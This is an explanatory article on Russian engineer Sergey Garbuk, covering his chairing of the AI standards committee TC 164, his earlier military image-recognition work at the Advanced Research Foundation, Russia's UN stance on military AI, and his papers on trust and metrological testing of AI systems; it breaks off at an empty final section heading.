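# Sergey Garbuk on Russian AI standardization and military uses of AI

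## Garbuk's career and how AI standards are made

Sergey Garbuk is a Russian engineer and research manager. In 2019 Garbuk became the first chair of Technical Committee 164 (TC 164), which prepares Russia's national standards for artificial intelligence, and still held the post in December 2025. Garbuk had earlier worked on AI at the Advanced Research Foundation, a state fund for high-risk defence research founded in 2012, which observers often compare to the US agency DARPA. Someone from defence research has therefore overseen the rules by which Russian developers test AI for hospitals, roads and farms. Garbuk also writes on military uses of AI and on how to measure what an AI system can do.

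### Career

Garbuk graduated in radio engineering from the Mozhaisky Military Engineering Institute in 1987, according to HSE University's staff profile, *Sergey Garbuk*. In 1993 he received a candidate of sciences degree, a research degree that HSE treats as equivalent to a PhD, and in 2004 he added a degree in public administration from the presidential academy that then trained Russian officials. The 1993 degree was in technical sciences, according to the Russian Institute of Standardization's introduction of him as a speaker (Российский институт стандартизации, 2025).

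Garbuk's HSE profile has no entry for the Advanced Research Foundation, so it gives no dates for his work there. He cannot have started before 2012, when the Foundation was created. He has been at HSE, a large state university in Moscow, since 2018, and became its director for research projects, which is more a manager's job than a laboratory scientist's. The director studies the market for research, builds a portfolio of paid orders, finds new customers and keeps the university's research departments in touch with them. The director also coordinates the centre that turns HSE's results into products.

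Rosstandart, the federal agency that approves Russia's national standards and sets up the committees that prepare them, created TC 164, its technical committee on AI, by order no. 1732 of 25 July 2019 and named Garbuk as chair. RVC, a state venture company, ran the secretariat. The committee first met twelve days after the order. In his slides for that meeting, *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (TC 164, 2019), Garbuk blamed three things for holding AI back: people did not trust the systems, there was no standard way to compare one system with another or with a skilled human, and systems did not fit together because their data formats differed. Standards might ease all three problems, which was the case for having a committee. Most of the uses he listed were civilian, such as medical diagnosis, driverless vehicles and spotting bad borrowers. But he also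 included the state armament programme among the state programmes the committee was to work with, through Rosstandart's plan for standardizing defence products.

By December 2025 Garbuk was also acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific and technical information. On 11 December he moderated a conference session on AI that TC 164 organised and VINITI hosted. The Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference* gives his titles as acting director of VINITI and chair of "TC 164/ITC 566". Committee 566 is the counterpart of TC 164 for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Radio Belarus' *Belarus to introduce 20-25 new AI standards in 2026* describes Belarus as an active member of the committee.

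The conference notice is a year old and gives no date for Garbuk's VINITI appointment, which was an acting one. The two chairs and the VINITI post are his latest positions backed by firm evidence, but he may no longer hold all of them in late 2026.

### What a standard is

A standard is an agreed document that fixes terms, requirements or test methods, so that buyers and sellers use words in the same sense and different laboratories get comparable results from the same test. Russian national standards carry the label GOST R and a number. The agency Rosstandart approves them for almost everything. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, it approved or updated more than 700, for goods ranging from red caviar and chak-chak (a honeyed pastry) to toys with built-in AI, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Глава Росстандарта Шалаев* (2026). In the same interview, the agency's head, Anton Shalaev,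 said that Rosstandart standardizes methods of testing AI, not the technologies themselves.

Shalaev's remark describes the ambition well, since it means that a developer may build a neural network in any way that passes the test. But it doesn't cover everything TC 164 produces. The committee also issues vocabularies, rules for data and guidance for managers, none of which involves testing.

Besides GOST R standards, Rosstandart adopts preliminary national standards (PNSTs) for a trial period, after which they are confirmed, changed or dropped based on experience. This suits a field in which nobody yet knows whether a given test method works, but a company that builds its testing around a PNST risks the method changing. PNSTs are common in AI. According to Moscow State University slides for a March 2024 meeting (МГУ, 2024), the committee had 43 GOST R standards and 33 preliminary ones.

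Both kinds are normally voluntary. A standard becomes binding when a law or regulation requires it, or when the parties to a contract write it in. If a hospital writes a GOST R on diagnostic software into a purchase contract, the supplier who signs has to meet the standard, even though no statute requires other suppliers to do so. In the 2019 slides, Garbuk described how this works in the United States, where private organisations draw up most standards by consensus, and federal agencies write the voluntary texts into regulations and use them in public procurement.

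Vladimir Krylov, a scientific consultant at the software company Artezio, expected that those who finance AI systems or decide whether to install them would come to require conformity with the AI standards. He doubted that the paperwork would increase patients' or doctors' trust in the systems. The standards committee also has to follow standards itself. In March 2022 Garbuk asked an extraordinary meeting of TC 164 to bring the committee's composition into line with GOST R 1.1-2020, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting* (2022).

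### Checking a system against a standard

Conformity assessment means checking whether a requirement has been met, which may involve a test, an inspection or a certificate. Garbuk sees it as the way to get AI into work where a wrong decision can kill or do great economic or environmental damage. In a statement that HSE University published with a set of Russian-Indian white papers on the subject, he said this depends on standard requirements for how to test such systems and objective confirmation that a given system meets them.

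The 2019 slides outline the procedure. An assessor gives the same test data to the AI system and to a qualified human operator, measures how well each performs, and issues a certificate if the system reaches the required quality. Garbuk's example of a suitable threshold was performance no worse than the operator's.

The result of comparing a system with a human depends on which human is chosen. Krylov illustrated this with figures that did not come from a trial. An average doctor worldwide diagnoses cancer correctly about 75% of the time, while elite clinics may reach 97%. A system that scored 85% would be an improvement for an ordinary clinic but a step down for an elite one, so a certificate of "human level" that didn't specify which humans could mislead either buyer. Krylov was complaining about a batch of draft medical standards from TC 164, which in Krylov's reading lacked any method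 for comparing the machine with the human. If that reading is right, the drafts still left out an idea that Garbuk had put before the committee at its first meeting.

### From proposal to approval

A Russian AI standard starts as a proposal for the national standardization plan. Member organisations of the standards committee, TC 164, can make proposals and later comment on the drafts. The *Artificial Intelligence Committee* of the software developers' association RUSSOFT lists among its tasks making proposals for the 2023 plan and giving expert opinions on TC 164 drafts.

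Once a topic is in the plan, a developer writes a first draft, revises it into a final draft after comments, and the committee passes the result to Rosstandart for approval. "Developer" here means the organisation that drafts the text, usually a university, institute or company with a stake in the subject. Yuri Hohlov, who chairs the committee's subcommittee on data, showed how long this takes. Hohlov (Хохлов, 2020), in *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы*, gave these planned dates for four drafts:

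| Draft GOST R | Developer | First draft | Final draft | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data architecture, part 4: security and privacy | An informatics centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences | 1 Sept 2020 | 15 Dec 2021 | 15 Dec 2022 |
| Big data: how to write a technical specification | HSE University | 1 Nov 2020 | 1 Nov 2021 | 1 Nov 2021 |
| Big data architecture, part 2: use cases | HSE University | 31 Dec 2020 | 31 Dec 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 |
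| Data sandboxes, part 1: general provisions | Chosen by competition | 1 Oct 2021 | 1 Feb 2022 | 1 May 2022 |

The plans thus allowed between seven months and more than two years from first draft to approval. The planned dates also changed. Elsewhere in the same slides, the date for the first draft on data sandboxes is 1 July 2020, fifteen months earlier than in the table.

The federal budget paid for all four, a marked difference from the American model that Garbuk had described a year earlier. Two of the four went to HSE, Garbuk's employer. According to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee* (2023), HSE was again among the developers of the standards approved in 2022, as was the state standardization institute, which helps Rosstandart supervise TC 164. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in any standards work, because the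 people who know enough to write a test method tend to work for organisations that will have to use it. But they mean that the committee's internal review is done by colleagues and can't replace an outside review.

Yakov Shpunt's (Шпунт) *Стандарты для ИИ в финальной стадии* describes the committee at that review stage. TC 164 had published the final versions of ten standards, three on basic terms and seven on medical technology, and had sent two of the vocabularies to its members for comment by 11 May. Several developers Shpunt interviewed welcomed a common language, but Krylov thought many of the texts were already out of date. Krylov said they were based on the assumption that an AI system is a model trained in isolation on labelled examples. Developers had since moved on to models pretrained on huge amounts of data and then adapted to a task, and to models that learn by trial and reward.

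How serious this is depends on how often the committee can revise its standards. Laurent Akopyan, who ran the company iPavlov, thought that AI standards would need correction at least every three to five years, which the timetable above could accommodate. Yulia Vdovina of the software firm BSS wanted updates once or twice a year. Most of the drafts in Hohlov's table would have taken a full year to go from first draft to approval, so Vdovina's pace would require a much lighter procedure for amendments, which she proposed.

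### One standard, step by step

Many TC 164 documents begin abroad because TC 164 is a mirror committee, which means it forms Russia's position for a matching international committee. That committee is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The decision to create SC 42 came at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017. TC 164 votes in SC 42, and Russian organisations turn finished international texts into GOST R standards.

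GOST R 72514-2026, on assessing the impact of an AI system, went through both halves of this process. The international text, ISO/IEC 42005, was a draft open to ballot when Andrey Ignatyev of HSE presented its progress at Moscow State University in March 2024. Voting had opened on 1 February and was due to close on 25 April, with publication planned for that December. The finished document is dated 2025, so the international side also ran somewhat late.

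The Institute of the Information Society, a member of TC 164, then made its own Russian translation and developed the national standard from it. TC 164 submitted the text and Rosstandart published it, as the institute announced in mid-March in *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* (2026). The standard took effect on 1 May 2026, a little over two years after the international ballot opened.

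The standard gives guidance to any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. Tatiana Ershova (Ершова, 2026), in *Yuri Hohlov spoke at the IT&MM 2026 plenary session*, writes that it covers how to assess a system's possible effects on individuals and social groups, at which points in the system's life to do so, and how to document the result. Annexes provide a classification of harms and benefits and a template. A company can follow all of this and still have an unreliable product, because the standard does not set a minimum level of accuracy.

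The standard also shows the limits of a chair's influence. Its substance came from SC 42's international experts, and an institute prepared the Russian text. Hohlov chairs that institute's board and the committee's data subcommittee. Garbuk's role was to chair the committee that submitted the standard, which is a reason to look for Garbuk's own views in signed papers and talks before turning to a GOST R.

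## Military and dual-use AI

Garbuk's best-documented military work was at the Advanced Research Foundation, where he headed the information research department. The Foundation answers to the Military-Industrial Commission, which reports directly to Russia's president. By September 2018 the Foundation was working on more than 50 projects, with laboratories at leading Russian universities and research institutes. Garbuk described one of these projects in an interview that month.

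### Recognising arms caches and aircraft

Garbuk said in Sputnik News' *Russia to Create Technology to Identify Terrorist Bases on Drone Photos* that the Foundation was developing software to recognise objects in aerial and satellite photographs. One of the project's two technologies searched drone photographs for arms caches and terrorists' shelters. The other detected aircraft, naval equipment and land weapons in satellite images, which Garbuk called a defensive task. The main developer was the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, a civilian university.

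"Defensive" describes the Foundation's intended use of the satellite software, but a program that finds aircraft on an airfield can warn of an attack or help someone plan one. *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018) reports that Russian military experts had both kinds of use in mind. They expected AI to speed up the analysis of satellite and radar data and to supply a library of targets that would help weapons with recognition and guidance.

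Garbuk said several field tests had confirmed that the technologies worked, and he expected the project to end in 2019. He gave no detection rate, false alarm count or description of the terrain, so it's hard to know how much the tests proved. Any such announcement should be treated with caution. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that the war in Ukraine had exposed a gap between Russia's claimed and actual military capabilities, and thought a similar gap was likely in AI.

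In January 2019 the Foundation's press service said that developers were still working on software to identify aircraft and vehicles in satellite images and determine their type, according to TASS's *Russian research agency to design AI-based technology for decoding satellite images*. Eighteen months later, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), by the US research organisation CNA, mentioned the 2019 announcement but reported no finished product. It is not known whether the Foundation finished on time or whether the armed forces ever used the software.

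The Vietnamese newspaper CAND (2018) published the interview on 27 September, when Garbuk was evidently still at the Foundation. HSE says he joined the university that year, so he either changed jobs in the last months of 2018 or held both posts for a while.

Most of the Foundation's other AI projects were robots. In its profile of the Foundation, CNA described Fedor, a humanoid robot for rescue work, nuclear sites and mine clearance, and Marker, a ground robot that engineers used to test machine vision, autonomous navigation and swarm control. The Foundation also helped develop Vityaz, an underwater vehicle that reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in May 2020 and navigated there by itself. The Foundation expected the human operator's role in ground robots like Marker to shrink gradually. CNA did not name Garbuk in connection with any of these robots.

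### The March 2018 proposal

Six months before the interview, the Foundation announced proposals to the Defence Ministry for standardizing AI. The proposals covered four lines of work: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and information support for a weapon's life cycle, including maintenance and logistics.

American accounts differ on what the Foundation wanted to standardize. Bendett wrote that the ministry was to standardize AI development along the four lines. CNA wrote that the Foundation had prepared proposals on AI standards and, separately, that it thought Russian AI development should follow the four lines. On that reading, the four lines were research priorities, and the standards could have been narrower or broader.

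The proposal suited a country with little money for AI, because common formats and test methods would let a ministry reuse work it had already paid for. Bendett put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at about 700 million rubles, or $12.5 million, while American and Chinese companies spent billions. Image recognition also remained a priority for the military. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews an article by the retired major general V. M. Burenok. Systems that process intelligence data and identify targets come first among the priorities he saw for military AI worldwide.

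No public source establishes what part Garbuk had in the proposal. Bendett and CNA both attributed it to the Foundation and named no individual. Garbuk ran the department whose work most closely matched the proposal's line on image recognition, so he may well have contributed, but his position doesn't establish that he drafted the text or even supported it.

A related document, the ten-point AI plan that Defence Ministry officials released after a conference in March 2018, gives a slightly better clue. *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI* (Bendett, 2018) sets out the plan in full. Under point eight, the Foundation, the Academy of Sciences and two civilian government bodies were to propose a system for assessing whether "intellectual technologies" comply with given requirements. This is very close to the certification scheme Garbuk presented to TC 164 the following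 year, which makes it more likely that he was involved. But armed forces routinely check what they buy against requirements, and someone else at the Foundation could easily have had the same idea.

The plan was not yet an official roadmap when Bendett wrote about it. It also assigned the Foundation and the Academy to prepare proposals for a national AI centre and called for war games to study how AI would change military operations.

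### What carries over from civilian to military use

Dual-use AI means AI methods or systems that serve both civilian and military purposes. *Hacking the Future*, a PIR Center chapter on new technologies and international security, uses the term more narrowly, for technologies first developed for fields such as medicine, industry and ecology and later adopted for defence. The Foundation's project doesn't fit this narrower definition neatly, because a defence agency commissioned the work from a civilian university. The limits of the term remain unsettled in Russian military economics, where Zakharov (Захаров, 2026), in *О понятии «двойное назначение» в отношении промышленной продукции*, examined how far it applies to industrial goods.

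Some parts of an AI system transfer easily between civilian and military uses, and others hardly at all. Image recognition is a good example. While the Foundation was working on its satellite software, other Russian developers were building a civilian product that involved a similar technical task. The Territory project ran from September 2017 to December 2019, according to *Neural network technologies for space imagery processing*, a presentation by the Russian delegation at the World Intellectual Property Organization. It aimed to process satellite data automatically for construction, forestry and mining. The developers assembled images, built a database of templates and wrote algorithms to detect objects, which are roughly the same steps needed to develop software that finds tanks.

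The transfer can be very direct. In *Recognizing Military Equipment From Satellite Images Using AI*, Vytrykush and Huzynets (2025) of Lviv Polytechnic in Ukraine started with ResNet50 and Xception, two widely used image networks that others had already trained. Such networks have learned to pick out edges, textures and shapes, which help in recognizing trucks as well as cats. The researchers kept most of the learned parameters fixed and retrained the rest on pictures of military equipment.

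That last step needs data, which is the first thing that does not carry over from civilian to military use. Anyone can photograph a forest and have the image checked on the ground. Vytrykush and Huzynets noted that openly available satellite images of military equipment are limited, so they added artificial ones and concluded that this was the best approach. However, a network may learn the quirks of the artificial images. Arms caches must be harder still, since the best-hidden ones never appear in a training set. Even civilian models need adapting from one task to the next. Researchers at Skoltech, a Moscow technical university, found no universal algorithm for environmental hazards, because a wildfire develops within hours and a drought over months or years.

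Military targets are harder to recognize because an adversary tries to hide them. Most of what civilian satellite software is used to find stays in place and isn't disguised, though a logging company may try to hide illegal felling. An army camouflages its vehicles, sets out decoys and moves equipment after a drone has passed. It will also study the software if it can. A field test therefore measures performance only against the concealment used in that test, and the result may not hold once the other side has learned what the software detects. Bendett reported in 2018 that Russian experts were also discussing whether enemy hackers could disable AI-driven weapons or turn them against Russian forces.

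Whether software is accurate enough also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In an invented example, software examines 10,000 small areas, ten of which contain an arms cache. It finds 90% of the caches and wrongly flags 1% of the empty areas, so it reports nine real caches and about 100 false ones, and only about one alarm in twelve is correct. This is excellent for an analyst, who has about 109 pictures to check instead of 10,000, but it would be disastrous for someone choosing where to drop a bomb. A buyer therefore can't judge from a certificate that gives only the accuracy whether the software is fit for a particular job.

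This raises some doubt about the threshold that Garbuk suggested to TC 164 in 2019, performance no worse than a qualified human operator's. A tired analyst may miss more caches than the software does but raise far fewer false alarms. Whether the software is then "no worse" depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which differs between a forestry office and an army.

### Garbuk's own writing

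Garbuk's publications on security are mostly about whether a system works and can withstand attack. In 2017 he published an article on automated tools for processing information in security systems, *Интеллектуальные автоматизированные средства тематической обработки информации в системах безопасности*. Its keywords include how well such tools solve security tasks, which suggests an early interest in measurement, though the keywords don't specify a measure.

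He made a clearer argument in a short conference paper, Garbuk (2023), in *Задачи информационной безопасности систем искусственного интеллекта*. It starts from the premise that machine learning raises its own information-security problems, which call for both technical and regulatory work. Because of these problems, a system may stop functioning properly or someone may compromise its data. Garbuk concluded that removing these risks by solving the problems would make AI systems more effective in use.

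Both risks could arise in the Foundation's project. An enemy who slipped mislabelled pictures into the training data could teach the software to overlook a certain type of vehicle. If the enemy obtained the trained model, they might work out from it what Russian satellites had photographed. These examples, which are not Garbuk's, show why his argument applies to military systems at least as well as to civilian ones.

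One objection is that nobody can remove these risks permanently, because an attacker who fails with one method will try another. Security work on a military system is therefore never complete, and a test can show at most that the system resists the attacks the testers thought of. Garbuk's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since even reducing a risk makes a system more useful.

In an article that Fink recounted, Burenok held that the ability to learn and adapt separates real AI from ordinary automated control, but he warned that letting a system change its own algorithms of action is very risky and has consequences nobody yet fully understands. This creates a more awkward problem for testing, because a system that changes itself in the field is no longer quite the system that passed the test. Anyone who relies on testing must either freeze the software after certification, and lose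 the adaptability Burenok prized, or keep testing it during use.

A system can also be secure and accurate and still serve an unlawful purpose. Garbuk's 2023 argument doesn't address this, which would be a lot to expect of a four-page paper on information security. He is also credited, with A. M. Gubinskii, on a 2020 book about AI strategies and military uses of AI in leading countries, and has reportedly written articles for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank. This account doesn't draw on the book or the articles, so it may lack his most direct statements on military AI.

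### Russia's position at the United Nations

The Russian state has set out its own view of military AI in two papers for the UN. It submitted *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239* in 2025 and a working paper in June 2026 (Russian Federation, 2026). Neither paper mentions Garbuk, and there is no sign that he helped to write them.

Russia's main aim in both is to prevent new restrictions. It argues that states have no agreed definition of an AI weapon, or even of AI, so they would not know what they were restricting. It also argues that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already applies in full to such weapons, and that AI can outperform a human operator and make strikes more accurate, which would reduce accidental harm to civilians. Russia therefore considers existing law, followed in good faith, to be enough for now.

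The point about definitions is fair, but Russia also insists on consensus, which lets any single state delay a definition, and with it any restriction, indefinitely. The claim about accuracy depends on test results, which states mostly do not share. Russia stressed in 2026 that the legal duty to review new weapons does not oblige a state to share its findings.

Russia accepts that humans must keep control of AI weapons. In 2025 it listed ways of doing so, including making systems more reliable, restricting the types of target, limiting where and for how long a system operates, testing it in realistic conditions, and admitting only trained operators. In its view, direct human control is not always necessary, but either a human operator or a higher-level control system must be able to step in and change what the weapon is doing. The control system may itself be automated, so the intervention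 might not come from a person. Responsibility for using the weapon falls on the official who sets its task and gives the order.

In 2018, according to Bendett, the official Russian position stressed that losing "meaningful human control" was inadmissible. By 2025 Russia was rejecting the phrase as a concept with no basis in law. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) described the Defence Ministry's guiding approach as still keeping a human in the loop, so military practice may have changed less than diplomatic language.

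Garbuk and the Russian state both want shared terminology and treat testing as a way to reduce risk. The 2025 paper also recommends prioritizing AI that gathers and processes information for human decisions, a description that broadly fits the software Garbuk was developing in 2018.

Garbuk and Russia seem to differ over who should check AI systems. Garbuk wants conformity assessment, at least for dangerous civilian work. In a 2026 paper, Russia called it inappropriate even to bring reliability, explainability and traceability into the UN discussions, arguing that such categories are subjective and not legal. It asked who would decide, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI was "responsible". Yet the same paper lists reliability among the benefits of military AI and among the means of human control. These two positions are compatible if Russia accepts reliability as an engineering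 goal that each state sets and checks for itself, and objects only to other states using it as a standard of judgment. But Garbuk's work on standards assumes that engineers can define and measure such qualities, which is hard to reconcile with calling them subjective. His civilian proposals don't show whether he would want outsiders to check Russian weapons.

Russia also wants states to discuss a clear distinction between civilian and military AI, and it opposes export controls that it considers discriminatory. A distinction based on use would be fairly easy to draw for finished products. The Foundation's satellite software and the Territory project, for example, would fall on opposite sides. It would be much harder to draw for the pretrained networks on which developers can build either kind.

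## Trust in AI systems and how to test them

Since 2017 Garbuk has published a series of papers on measuring how well an AI system performs its tasks, and one on why "trust" is a risky word to use about machines.

### The argument about "trust"

In 2019 Garbuk ranked lack of trust first among the obstacles to AI. Garbuk (2020), in *The features of using the concept of “trust” in the area of artificial intelligence*, warned about the word "trust" itself. His premises are that the word's history in the human sciences limits how far it fits AI and information technology in general, and that ignoring these limits can have dangerous consequences when "trustworthy" systems handle especially critical tasks.

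The argument needs an intermediate step, because the word is dangerous only if it leads people to expect something that a machine can't offer. Research on trust between people suggests what that might be. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this research as saying that to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to them because one expects good of them, and that ability, benevolence and integrity make a person worthy of trust. A diagnostic program may have the ability, but a doctor who relies on it as they would on a colleague is also counting on benevolence and integrity, which it lacks. A colleague who is unsure about a scan will ask for a second opinion out of concern for the patient, while a program will do so only if someone has built that in. This reading goes beyond Garbuk's own summary.

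The philosopher Elena Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, thinks people do overrate machines in this way. In her view, they know that other people lie, cheat and make mistakes, so they put their hopes in machines that seem objective. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the label "trusted" makes the problem worse. An experiment could settle this by giving one group of radiologists a program described as "trusted" and another group the same program with its measured error rate, then counting how many of the program's mistakes each group caught.

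### The international definition and the Russian debate

International standards use "trustworthiness" in a narrower sense. Mattioli and colleagues quote a draft ISO/IEC standard that defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition requires evidence and leaves out goodwill, so an engineer who keeps to it avoids the confusion that Garbuk describes.

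The definition still does not specify whose expectations count or how well a system must meet them. ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI (ISO, 2020), expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. Without a level, calling a system "trustworthy" is about as vague as calling a person "tall". Garbuk's objection is therefore strong when a system is simply called "trustworthy", but much weaker against a claim such as "this program met requirement X in test Y".

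His committee used the word "trust" inconsistently. The international subcommittee SC 42 has a working group called "Trustworthiness", but in his 2019 slides Garbuk called its Russian counterpart "Quality of AI systems". He defined quality as the degree to which a system's significant characteristics meet the user's requirements on a specific task, and treated "quality" and "trusted" systems as the same thing. Yet the slides also listed a planned standard on ways of ensuring trust, and the resulting standard, GOST R 59276-2020, has "trust" in its title. Garbuk himself had used "trustworthiness" in a title in 2018. He evidently wanted people to use the word carefully rather than abandon it.

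Other Russian authors have kept the term "trust" without taking up Garbuk's argument. Kobrinskii (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence technologies*, called trust a key factor in the spread of AI. The paper appeared in the same journal that had published Garbuk's warning four years earlier, but its 55 references don't include his article. Kobrinskii still partly meets Garbuk's objection by dividing trust into parts, such as trust in data and models, the limits within which a method applies, and validation. Unlike trust in general, most of these are things an engineer can check.

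The word has several other meanings in Russian writing. In the legal study *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vashurina starts from psychological definitions, one of which describes trust as an attitude with emotional, cognitive and behavioural components. She then judges trust in AI from a survey in which 24% of respondents thought AI would get out of human control and almost 40% doubted that it could serve customers better than people do. Someone could easily fear losing control of AI and still think it could serve customers better. Arutyun Avetisyan, who directs the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, equates "trustedness" with *bezopasnost*, which can mean either safety or security, in a footnote to slides on trusted systems (2025). *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (2022), a paper on "trusted AI" that Avetisyan wrote with nineteen others, starts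 from the new threats the technology has brought. The word thus covers a feeling, the security of software and performance in a test, which supports Garbuk's first premise.

The confusion could soon have practical effects. Petr Ganelin's slides on testing AI technologies describe a working group that was to test products for a register of trusted AI solutions. A hospital that finds a product in such a register still needs to know which task the testers examined and under what conditions. At a forum on trusted AI in May 2026, Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov argued that requirements for trusted systems must match what existing technology can do. They complained that legislative proposals lacked clear criteria or tools for checking compliance.

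Trufanova's view is closest to Garbuk's. She treats trustworthy AI as a question about knowledge, namely whether the system's output is accurate and reliable, and concludes that reliability is high only for certain narrow tasks. But she considers the problem social rather than technical and would leave every decision about people's lives and well-being to a human, whereas Garbuk wants to certify AI for medical diagnosis and driverless vehicles. Her rule is hard to apply to a car, which may have to brake before anyone can approve it. But a certificate doesn't settle who is responsible after a crash, the question she cares about most.

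### Intellimetry

In *Intellimetry as a way to ensure AI trustworthiness* (2018), a paper for a conference in Limassol, Garbuk proposed a separate field, "Applied Intellimetry", for methods of measuring the functionality and quality of intelligent systems. Its purpose is to confirm that a system meets requirements. "Applied" means that the aim is to measure performance on particular tasks rather than intelligence in general.

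A measurement needs a quantity, a scale and something to compare the result with. The main quantity is functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives the right results on its intended task. The scale depends on the task. For airport baggage screening, which the 2019 slides listed as a subject for a standard, the scale might be the share of forbidden objects the software finds in X-ray images and its false alarm rate.

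Garbuk and Bakeev (2017), in *Competitive quality assessment of intellectual data processing technologies*, reviewed Russian and foreign contests for data-analysis software and suggested comparing such software with a human operator's work. A contest only ranks the entrants, so even the winner may be useless. An airport, for example, learns more by comparing the software with a screener who already does the job.

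But comparing an AI system with a human works only where a competent human exists. The 2019 slides divide AI systems into two types. The first type replaces an operator who can do the task well if given enough time, usually with data that suit human senses, such as pictures or speech. The second type handles artificial or very high-dimensional data, which people are inherently bad at processing. Beating a human at such a task proves little, so the required performance has to be based on what the job needs. For example, if software predicts turbine failures from thousands of sensor readings, the owner can work out how many missed failures would be too expensive.

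Garbuk also had to choose between examining a system's results and examining how its developers made it. He chose to test the results, which lets an assessor treat a neural network as a closed box. This is useful when nobody can explain the network's decisions. The slides describe the other approach as building trust through transparency, explainability, controllability and robustness, and give as an example IBM's 2018 proposal that suppliers publish a declaration of conformity.

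Mattioli and colleagues conclude that nobody can strictly measure trustworthiness, although one can place each of its attributes on a scale. In strict metrology, the science of measurement, one measures a physical property by comparing it with a reference quantity of the same kind, and trustworthiness is not such a property. This objection does not rule out counting a program's errors, but combining the error count with scores for security, explainability and other attributes into one grade is much harder.

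They propose to do it in two steps. A function *u*ᵢ converts the result *x*ᵢ for each attribute to a score between 0 and 1, and a function *F* combines the scores:

*u*(*x*) = *F*(*u*₁(*x*₁), …, *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

*F* is usually a weighted sum, which can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.98 for accuracy and 0.30 for security gets 0.64, the same as one that scores 0.64 for both. A weighted sum also assumes that the attributes don't interact. Mattioli and colleagues suggest a more complicated function that allows for interactions, the Choquet integral, but in 2023 they had not finished this part of their work.

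Garbuk's 2019 slides avoid the problem by setting three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- Functionality: its performance on the task exceeds a set threshold.
- Safety: its operation creates no unacceptable threat to users, third parties or the environment.
- Predictability: it meets the first two conditions with a given probability in all possible operating conditions.

Accuracy can't make up for poor safety under this scheme, but if two systems pass, a buyer can't tell which is better. The third condition is also extremely hard to meet, since no test can include all possible operating conditions.

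### Test data as a measuring instrument

Much of Garbuk's later work is about that last problem. Garbuk, Shamina and Yashin (2024), in *Метрологическая модель процесса оценивания функциональных характеристик систем искусственного интеллекта*, treat a set of test data as a measuring instrument. A test set that doesn't represent real use gives a wrong error rate, just as a badly made thermometer gives a wrong temperature. They propose three ways to model the measurement error, using reference data sets, an assessment of how representative the test set is, and reference machine-learning algorithms. The last presumably works like calibration: if an algorithm with known performance does unexpectedly well on a new test set, the set is too easy.

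Suppose a hospital tests a program on 3,000 chest X-rays and finds no errors. If the trials are independent and the program's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is just under 0.1%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, provided that the X-rays are representative of the images the program will be used on. A single error in the 3,000 would raise this upper limit to about 0.16%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without an error is about 3/*n*.

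The limit depends heavily on both assumptions. If the images came from only 300 patients, and the program tended to get all ten images of a patient right or all ten wrong, the hospital would have something closer to 300 trials and a limit of about 1%. If every test image came from a fixed X-ray machine, but 5% of the hospital's images come from portable machines at the bedside, the test would not measure the program's errors on the portable images. If the program failed on all of those, its overall error rate would be about 5%, some fifty times the apparent limit.

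A tester therefore has to know which conditions to vary. In *Decomposition method of functional characteristics of artificial intelligence systems*, Garbuk (2025) proposes dividing what AI systems do into elementary intellectual functions, modelled on the structure of human intelligence, and giving each class of functions its own list of conditions that a test must vary. Testers then wouldn't need to start from scratch for each new product. If recognizing a shape were one such function, for example, they might always have to vary lighting, angle and background, whether the shape was a tumour or a tank.

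The human model is doubtful because neural networks also fail in ways that people don't. The paper's references range from Sechenov's *Reflexes of the Brain* to Jung and a modern book on the frontal lobes, and a classification based on them may fit people well. But changing a few pixels, which no human would notice, can make a network misread an image, and a list based on human vision could easily leave out such changes. A system might also pass tests of each function separately and fail when a task combines them.

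Garbuk's latest papers describe existing tests as too narrow. Sharova and Garbuk (2026) found in *Методы оценки качества систем компьютерного зрения* that methods for assessing computer vision cover different aspects of quality and often give an incomplete picture of how a system works in real conditions. Their second paper that year, *Комплексная динамическая оценка качества систем компьютерного зрения*, adds that the traditional focus on accuracy neglects robustness, interpretability and the effect on the user.

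### Attacks and leaks

Attackers cause a different problem than unrepresentative samples do. The keywords of Garbuk's 2023 paper on the security of machine learning include functional correctness and data confidentiality. An ordinary test covers only part of functional correctness and doesn't cover data confidentiality.

Random trials measure a system's average error rate, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A program with an error rate of 0.1% misreads one image in a thousand, and an attacker who finds or makes such an image can use it repeatedly. The error rate under attack may then approach 100%, so testers have to search for these failures deliberately. In 2019 Garbuk's committee planned standards for measuring resistance to such attacks but had not yet set a date for them.

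A data leak may not affect functional correctness. A medical program can diagnose all 3,000 X-rays correctly even if an outsider can extract patients' records from it, so confidentiality needs a separate test.

### From a measurement to a decision

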